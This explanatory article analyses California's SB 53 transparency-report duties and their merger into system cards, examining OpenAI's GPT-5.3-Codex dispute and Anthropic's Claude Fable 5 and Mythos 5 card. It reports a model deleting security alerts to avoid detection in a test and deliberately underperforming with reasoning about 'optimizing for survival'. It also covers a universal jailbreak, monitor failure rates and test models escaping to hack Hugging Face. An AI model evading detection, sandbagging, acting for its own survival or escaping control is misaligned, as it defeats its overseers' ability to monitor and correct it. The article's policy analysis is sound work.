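# California SB 53 transparency reports at model release and their merger with system cards

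## What California requires when a frontier model is released

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a state law on the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The biggest developers must maintain a frontier AI framework on their websites explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Every developer of a covered model must also publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Most of the leading companies already published a system card or model card at release, describing the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. SB 53 lets developers include the required information in that card.

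In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, submit to outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it and convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 sets no safety standard, gives the state no power to stop a release and leaves the content of the reports largely to the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and asks developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

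### Who the Act covers

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on the computing power used to train its model and on its revenue. Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, reproduced with the rest of the enacted bill in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that learns from a broad data set, has a general purpose and can be adapted to many distinct tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model, so a company that builds on last year's model cannot restart the count. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of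 California's figure.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory whose parent company exceeds that threshold counts as large. Every frontier developer must provide a short descriptive report at release. Large frontier developers must also provide summaries of their risk assessments and the standing framework. Wiener told legislators that the Act applies to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters are.

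The revenue threshold drew the most principled objection. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet jointly argued that small firms can also build dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. They also cited the Governor's own working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener replied that start-ups should not carry the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The lower tier partly addresses the objection, since a small company with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations still has to publish basic facts about it, though not a summary of its dangers. A company whose model stays below that computing threshold doesn't have to publish anything, however capable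 the model is.

Outsiders also have trouble checking who is covered. Developers do not have to publish training compute, so a reader who finds no report for a new model often cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or was not covered by it. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the three definitions, which only the legislature can change. The department must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the Act applies. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must also consider whether a developer can tell that the Act applies before it trains a model.

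### What counts as catastrophic risk

The risk summaries concern catastrophic risk alone, so this definition fixes how much a large developer has to report about a model's dangers. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model, including storage and use, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

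- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

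The enacted text covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. The draft text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), was broader and covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". On a plain reading, the enacted text does not cover an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model step by step. Developers may well test for that danger and publish what they find, but the Act does not require them to.

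### Release and substantial modification

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Section 22757.11 defines deploying a model as giving a third party access to it for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore give an outside tester such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute access to an unreleased model without publishing anything first.

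The definition of deployment sets no minimum number of users and does not require public access. Under this wording, a preview for a dozen paying customers is deployment, even if a wider release comes later. It is less clear whether a preview counts when participants both use the model in their work and send back test results, because the answer depends on which purpose is primary.

A model used only by the company's own staff needs no transparency report, because it has not reached a third party. A large frontier developer must still send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, although the July draft would have made them public.

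The Act does not define "substantially modified". Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Because each large developer sets its own criteria, two companies could make the same kind of update and reach opposite conclusions about whether a report is due. Once published, the criteria bind the developer, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so for them the phrase has neither a statutory nor a published definition.

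### The eleven items

Section 22757.12(c) lists seven descriptive items that every frontier developer must publish and four summaries that only a large frontier developer must add. The full text is in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The items below are numbered in statutory order. The statute gives no examples, so those below are for an imaginary developer.

| No. | What the developer must publish | An entry that would satisfy it |
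|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its website | The address of the company's home page |
| 2 | A way for a person to contact it | An e-mail address or web form open to the public |
| 3 | The model's release date | "Release date: 3 March 2026" |
| 4 | The languages the model supports | "English, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese" |
| 5 | The kinds of output it supports | "Text and images; no audio or video" |
| 6 | Its intended uses | "Coding, research and office work" |
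| 7 | Restrictions or conditions that apply generally to its use | "No use in weapons development; users must be 18 or over" |
| 8 | A summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's framework | A paragraph on the tests for help with biological weapons, unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control |
| 9 | A summary of their results | "The model crossed our threshold for biology and stayed below the one for cyberattack" |
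| 10 | A summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved | "One outside body tested an early version for two weeks; nobody outside tested the final one" |
| 11 | A summary of other steps taken to fulfil the framework for this model | "Our safety committee reviewed the results and approved release with added filters" |

Anyone can check items 1 to 7 in a few minutes, and a developer meets the first by publishing on its own site. Items 8 to 11 call for judgement, and their content depends on the developer's own framework. That framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, review before release, the use of third parties, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risk from internal use. The statute does not set any thresholds or specify which tests a company should run. Item 8 asks for a summary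 of the assessments done under the framework, so a developer whose framework requires little assessment can meet it with a brief summary.

The list in section 22757.12(c) has no separate item for safeguards. In September, the Assembly committee described the report as including "mitigation steps, and evaluations of their effectiveness", but that phrase does not appear in the section. The committee's reading has to rest on item 11, which covers safeguards only to the extent that the developer's framework calls for them. The list also omits the reasons for releasing a model that has crossed a threshold.

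### The merger clause

System cards were voluntary before 2026, but they already contained some of the information legislators wanted. In its July analysis, the Assembly committee quoted two examples from the Governor's working group. Google disclosed in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI warned in its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and other companies already did, and that without a legal duty, competitive pressure might lead developers to disclose less.

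A legislative committee thought model cards varied so widely in detail that some models could appear safer than others merely because of how much their developers had written. In the Act's findings, the legislature said that reporting was not consistent and sufficient across developers and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Under section 22757.12(c)(3), however, a developer that publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" is "deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph".

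On its face, the clause governs only the form of publication. It sets no template, minimum level of detail or required label, so a developer need not use the words "transparency report" or mention SB 53 in the card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (October 2025) took the clause to protect companies that "already disclose this information" in their cards. That protection depends on the card containing the required items, so a long card that omits the supported languages falls short of paragraph (1), however much it contains on biological weapons. Because the clause applies paragraph by paragraph, the same card could still comply with paragraph (2), which covers the four risk summaries.

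The clause refers to "a larger document" in the singular, so it is unclear whether it covers a company that spreads the eleven items over a card, a framework and several web pages. Paragraph (1) requires clear and conspicuous publication. A sentence deep in a two-hundred-page card arguably fails that test, but the clause could also be read as making such placement acceptable, since it deems the paragraph satisfied. Paragraph (1) also requires publication before or at the same time as deployment. The clause is more naturally read as covering where the information appears and leaving the deadline unchanged, though a late publisher could argue that "deemed in compliance" covers the deadline too.

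Under paragraph (4), a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A company can therefore comply even if its card falls well below its competitors' cards, which weakens the pressure on it to match them.

### How the release duty changed during 2025

When SB 53 passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, it dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure requirements in early July, after the working group's final report (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*).

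That version had a single tier of large developers and required a more detailed report from them than the final law does. A developer had to publish the results of its risk assessments, the steps it took in response, and the results of any assessment by a contracted third party. It also had to disclose how much time and access the third party had before release, whether the third party was independent, and any limits the developer had placed on the third party's work or freedom to speak. If deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the report had to explain why the developer decided to go ahead and describe the limitations of the assessments.

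On 16 July the Assembly committee, with the bill author's agreement, tightened the text further. Developers would have to explain why their evidence supported their stated results and disclose whether the model had reached a threshold for catastrophic risk or dangerous capability. The committee also removed the condition on the reasoning requirement, so developers would have to justify every covered release. This draft did not include the seven descriptive items or a merger clause.

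Wiener introduced the text of 5 September on the Assembly floor after talks with the Newsom administration and other parties, and it is substantially the same as the enacted law. It has the two tiers of developer, the eleven items and the merger clause. It replaced the fuller accounts with summaries and dropped the requirements to explain the decision to deploy and to disclose constraints on outside evaluators, along with an earlier provision for independent audits from 2030. In its September analysis, the committee attributes the narrowing to a wish to meet opponents' concerns, but does not link the merger clause to any particular request.

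The bill's sponsors had written in a letter of support that "22757.12(c)(3)" was based on the working group's call for transparency about safety cases (structured arguments by a developer that a model is safe enough). In early July, that number referred to the duty to explain a risky deployment. By September it referred to the merger clause, but the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), meant to brief senators before their final vote, still reprinted the letter with the old reference.

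The bill's last stage took three days. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the committee approved the amended bill on 11 September by 12 votes to 1, the Assembly passed it the next day by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to the amendments on 13 September by 29 to 8. At the committee hearing, Wiener described the safety disclosures as "streamlined and simplified", and no speaker mentioned system cards.

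### False statements, redactions and penalties

The Act leaves much of the content to developers, which makes its rule against false statements more important. Section 22757.12(e) forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. It also forbids a large frontier developer to make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must be met, so an honest but unreasonable belief is no defence. The July draft had no such exception.

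The bans depend on a statement's subject, so they cover blog posts and interviews as well as transparency reports. In a merged card, they cover the passages on catastrophic risk and on the framework, but not, for example, a misleading benchmark score that has no bearing on either.

A developer may redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must then describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to request unredacted copies; section 22757.12 has no matching provision. The three trade associations still thought the rule too burdensome and argued that developers should not have to disclose such information at all.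 The duty to summarise may make redaction rare, because a developer can leave a sensitive test out of its summary without redacting anything, and so without having to justify the omission.

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, breaks the ban on false statements, fails to report a critical safety incident or does not follow its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of violating the Act over GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so watchdog groups can complain publicly but cannot bring such a case. The maximum penalty equals 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the upper tier, and it is unclear from the section whether a report that lacks four items counts as one violation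 or four. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also publish items 1 to 7, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

The July draft set penalties ranging from $10,000 for an unknowing violation without serious danger to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that put lives at risk. It also gave first offenders at the lowest penalty level 30 days to fix a violation after notice from the Attorney General, and developers could cure a missing or late document by publishing it. The enacted law has no cure period, although the trade associations asked for one of at least 60 days. xAI's 2026 model cards raise the question of what happens when a large developer publishes its card a week after launch. Such a developer has no statutory grace period.

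## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the Midas Project's allegation

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that can plan, write and run software over many steps, and published its system card the same day. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately. OpenAI delayed full access through its API, which lets developers build the model into their own programs. Within a week the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune wrote that the dispute might become the first test of the law.

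It is uncertain whether GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI release that the Act covered. OpenAI does not give training compute in the card, and a January update to an older model might have counted as a substantial modification. OpenAI's public reply to the Midas Project did not dispute that the Act applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows no visible effect of the change in the law. It continues a series of tests from the company's 2025 cards for o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and does not mention SB 53 or California.

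### The eleven items in the card

| No. | Item | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website | No entry, but the card is on OpenAI's own site |
| 2 | Means of contact | Nothing |
| 3 | Release date | The publication date, which was also the release date |
| 4 | Supported languages | Nothing |
| 5 | Kinds of output | No list, though a reader can infer text and code |
| 6 | Intended uses | Coding and long tasks that involve research and tools; not conversation |
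| 7 | General restrictions | Limits on cybersecurity use; the company's usage policies are a separate document |
| 8 | Summary of risk assessments | Tests on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| 9 | Results | A rating in each category, with scores for many tests |
| 10 | Third-party evaluators | Four named bodies, with some detail on their access |
| 11 | Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, and an internal review of whether they were sufficient |

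The card is strongest on the four summaries, which call for judgement, and weakest on the simple facts. It gives no means of contact and does not list languages or output types. OpenAI may well provide these elsewhere on its site, but the merger clause may not cover information spread across several pages. These omissions matter little for safety, but they would be easier to prove than any claim about risk, because a court would only have to read the card. The Midas Project's complaint, as Fortune reported it, was about something else.

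### What OpenAI reported about catastrophic risk

OpenAI assessed the model under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its standing policy on severe risks. The framework covers three "tracked" areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and while still in development if it reaches Critical.

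These thresholds address larger disasters than the Act does. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though it says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. The Act names nuclear and radiological weapons, but they fall outside the three areas OpenAI tracks, and the card has no tests for them. Because item 8 follows the developer's own framework, neither gap clearly breaches the Act.

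The most important result was in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had never before treated a model as High. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It could not rule it out either, so it applied the rating as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests:

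- **Capture the flag:** professional-level puzzles in which the model must break into software to find a hidden string. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- **CVE-Bench:** finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. It scored 90 per cent against 87 for its predecessor, on the 34 of 40 challenges that OpenAI managed to run.
- **Cyber Range:** attacks in several stages on simulated networks. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor. One success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.

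OpenAI considers good scores on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack.

One Cyber Range run is relevant to the later dispute. In a scenario that required the model to avoid detection, it set off too many alarms. It then found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed, used it to reach the alarm system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI closed the gap, and the model kept trying similar routes without success. The run shows an ability that would make a model with hostile aims harder to supervise, but it is not evidence that this model had such aims, because the model was playing an attacker.

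OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in biology and chemistry, as it had the other GPT-5 models. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored below the 42 per cent median of 19 scientists with doctorates, but on 350 virology questions it beat the median expert's 22.1 per cent. OpenAI ruled out a High rating in AI self-improvement, a level it equates with the work of a good mid-career research engineer.

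Four outside bodies tested the model, and the card gives different amounts of detail on each:

- **Irregular,** a security company, tested a near-final version. The model succeeded on 86 per cent of its network-attack challenges, 72 per cent of those on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 per cent of those on evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in a harder set of long attack scenarios.
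- **Apollo Research,** which studies deception by AI models, also tested a near-final version. It gave the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The model rarely acted covertly, but in some tests it deliberately underperformed, and in some of those its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival".
- **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** had early access. It found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.
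- **The UK AI Security Institute** had early access to the model and to a version with OpenAI's blocking system switched on. In about ten hours it built a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards on many different requests. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak worked on 77.8 per cent of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

Item 10 covers the extent of third-party involvement. OpenAI gives the British team's hours, but not how long the other three had access to the model. It also does not say whether it limited what any of the four could publish, a disclosure that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required.

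OpenAI uses four layers of safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. An automated monitor checks conversations, and the company can restrict or ban accounts the monitor flags. Users who often need the riskier functions must verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI also published evidence of the monitor's weaknesses. On deliberately hard examples, it caught 77.8 per cent of dangerous user prompts, and most of what it flagged was harmless. Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking it and found six complete universal jailbreaks and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, mainly because new jailbreaks would be hard to find and users who succeeded would still face detection. The British result casts some doubt on the claim that jailbreaks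 would be hard to find, although that team consists of specialists and most attackers are not specialists.

Much of this detail goes beyond the statutory minimum. The dispute arose over safeguards of another kind, which protect against the model itself.

### The allegation and OpenAI's reply

The Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It might deceive the staff who use it, sabotage their research or copy itself out of the company's control.

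OpenAI addressed the subject in the card's subsection on internal deployment. It accepted that a model with strong cyber skills might succeed at sabotage or escape if it also tended towards such behaviour and could carry out a long series of actions without human direction, which OpenAI calls long-range autonomy. It had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex had the tendency or the autonomy. Five months earlier, the company had begun to monitor its own staff's use of its coding models. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before they took effect. OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, which would set out the company's protections against a risk and the danger that remains.

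In a note at the end of the subsection, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would make this explicit in future versions.

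The Midas Project did not accept the note. It argued that the High rating had triggered the requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). On this view, OpenAI violated state law as well as its own promise.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. The company based its conclusion about autonomy on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff that advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

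The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which choose their own safety plans, may change them, and must follow them and be honest about them.

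Johnston returned to the argument in July, after OpenAI models under test broke out of a closed environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted him as saying that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were now. The attack suggests that OpenAI's exemption, even on the company's own reading, could last only a few months. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy in February, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system.

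### Testing the two readings

The disputed line is in a table with a row for each threshold. One column describes the risk, and the next lists "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The text about autonomy is in the risk column. The requirement is in the safeguards column and does not mention autonomy.

The framework's layout gives OpenAI's reading some support. For High cyber ability, the risk column lists two dangers, that attackers could carry out far more cyberattacks and that a model could get past OpenAI's own controls. The passage on the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, the one against misalignment addresses a danger that arises only with autonomy. Under the framework, OpenAI also chooses safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a given deployment could cause severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote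 its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written before the dispute, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but added "probably", so at least one reader had already found the text uncertain.

The wording of the safeguards column favours the Midas Project. Conditions in that column appear on the same line as the requirement they limit, as with misuse safeguards for "external deployment" and misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment". A condition about autonomy would naturally have gone there too. Another table in the framework calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any tracked area. The line in the cybersecurity row adds little to that rule on OpenAI's reading, but on the Midas Project's reading it also covers models with High cyber ability and limited autonomy.

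The framework also allows a middle position, in which a model's autonomy affects how OpenAI meets the requirement but not whether the requirement applies. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that OpenAI can use to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. On this reading, OpenAI would have had to argue, with evidence, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long, in a report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. This seems the best reading of the document as a whole, because it makes no passage redundant. Writing the report would also have taken OpenAI little effort if the evidence was good.

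The evidence on long-range autonomy was thin, however. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. The same card described the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI's observation about tens of hours also suggests improvement. These findings do not prove that the model could carry out a complete attack without direction, which is what the framework means by long-range autonomy, and its failure on Irregular's long scenarios is evidence that it could not. Apollo warned that the gains in sabotage ability might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about internal deployment relied partly on such inability.

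OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but it proceeded as if the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that reliably. The framework does not expressly require equal caution in both cases. Still, OpenAI had less reason to be confident about autonomy than its public reply implied.

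### A compliance statement inside a system card

Before 2026, the note about ambiguous wording would have mattered mainly to researchers and critics. Once SB 53 was in force, it could also count as a statement about OpenAI's compliance with its framework, and so fall under the Act's rule on false statements. OpenAI could argue that it made the statement in good faith and that its reading was reasonable, but that exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading would not excuse a failure to apply safeguards that the framework required.

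The note also raises the question of how a company may change its framework. OpenAI presented the note as clarifying what the framework had always meant, and a clarification would not trigger the Act's duty to publish and justify a material change. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI narrowed a safety commitment through a paragraph deep in a product document, just as the commitment first applied.

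Merging the report with the system card let outsiders check the argument about autonomy against the Cyber Range results and the findings of Apollo and CAISI, which appeared in the same document. A bare report of eleven short entries would have contained far less to check. But in a separate report the note would have belonged under item 11, the steps taken to fulfil the framework, where a reader interested in compliance would look first. In the card the note had no legal label, and a person who read only the framework would not have known of it.

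The claim that OpenAI failed to follow its frontier AI framework assumes that the Preparedness Framework was that framework under the Act in February, which is less certain than the February coverage suggested. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July Nolan called the same framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's February reply disputed what the text meant and, as reported, did not deny being bound by it. If another document was the statutory framework at the time, the claim would need a different basis, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply.

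OpenAI settled the question for later releases on 28 May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the European Union. OpenAI calls this document "our Frontier AI Framework" under the Act. Its second cyber tier repeats the old High threshold almost word for word but omits the line about misalignment safeguards. Instead, OpenAI makes a general promise to apply appropriate measures and to withhold a model whose remaining risks are too high. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, and the company says some practices under it go beyond what the law requires.

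The disputed commitment is therefore now outside the document that OpenAI has designated for SB 53. A watchdog making the Midas Project's argument today would first have to show that the older framework still binds the company. It could cite the new document's statement that the two frameworks "together describe" OpenAI's practices.

In the new framework, OpenAI also describes its release documents differently. It equates the Act's transparency report with what it calls a Safety and Security Model Report, and mentions system cards as another place where it publishes details. It does not say whether the model report will be public. If the report stays private, the system card must still contain the eleven items, whatever OpenAI calls it.

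### Enforcement up to December 2026

As of December 2026, neither the Attorney General nor any court was publicly known to have acted on the allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex, or on any other claim that a developer broke SB 53 when releasing a model. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI transparency and safety laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so a confidential inquiry is possible.

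The Midas Project made a second complaint in September, claiming that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but released GPT-6 Astra without publishing them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Missing publications are easier to check than the meaning of a safeguards clause, but this complaint too had led to no known enforcement action.

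Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena at the end of September. The subpoena announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), described a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. The office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. It named two new children's safety laws that it was ready to enforce but did not mention SB 53.

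On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from those practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

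These claims rest on general California law rather than SB 53's penalty provision, and the central events took place in a test environment, where the Act requires no transparency report. The case could still affect release documents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive, and a court would have to judge that by comparing what the company published with what it did.

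## Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one system card for two releases

Anthropic set out its plans for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, before the Act's main duties took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI named its framework for the Act in late May 2026. Anthropic wrote that a new Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its policy on extreme risks since 2023, would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The company already published system cards with new models, and it wrote that the Act would make "those types of transparency practices" mandatory.

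Anthropic's choice settles which promises count as part of its statutory framework, a question that complicated the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. Anyone claiming that Anthropic failed to follow that framework has to point to a promise in the FCF, not one that appears only in the RSP. But Anthropic applies the FCF and the RSP together in its release documents.

### The card and the eleven items

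On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new language model in two forms with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, programs that detect certain kinds of request and block them or pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and at first only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software, could use it. The Act counts access by selected partners as deployment, so a report was due for both forms. Anthropic covered both in a single document, its *System Card* (2026).

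Anthropic wrote that it tested the model's risks as outlined in the RSP and the FCF. The introduction and the chapters on catastrophic risk do not mention SB 53 or California, though they name the Irish company that provides the models in the European Economic Area. Readers unaware of the December statement therefore cannot tell that the references to the FCF connect the card to California law.

| No. | Item | What the card contains |
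|---|---|---|
| 1 | Website | Company address on the cover |
| 2 | Means of contact | Link to a support page |
| 3 | Release date | The cover date, which was also the release date |
| 4 | Supported languages | A statement that Claude is multilingual, with no list |
| 5 | Kinds of output | Text only |
| 6 | Intended uses | General use for Fable 5; defence of critical software for Mythos 5 |
| 7 | General restrictions | Link to the Usage Policy; a ban on using Claude to develop competing models |
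| 8 | Summary of risk assessments | Tests on chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment and cyberattack |
| 9 | Results | A verdict against each threshold, with scores |
| 10 | Third-party evaluators | About a dozen named bodies |
| 11 | Other steps under the framework | Classifiers, access controls, security measures and internal review |

This card is easier to check than OpenAI's February card because most of the descriptive items are in the first two pages of the introduction. The weakest entry is item 4, because a Swahili speaker can't tell from the statement that output quality "varies by language" whether the model supports Swahili. Anthropic's website also has a Transparency Hub, with a table for each model that lists its release date, acceptable uses and ways to get access. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Anthropic's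 documents contain little about how it built the models, but none of the eleven items requires that.

The FCF covers radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones, but the card has no section on radiological or nuclear risks. Item 8 required a summary only if Anthropic assessed those risks for this model, and it is unclear from the card whether Anthropic did.

### Chemical and biological weapons

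The RSP and the FCF share two thresholds in this area. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic treated the new model as CB-1, as it had several earlier models. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on image-based virology questions, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. It did worse on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, succeeding for 2 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic gave more weight to its expert testers and said it would need compelling evidence to classify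 the model lower.

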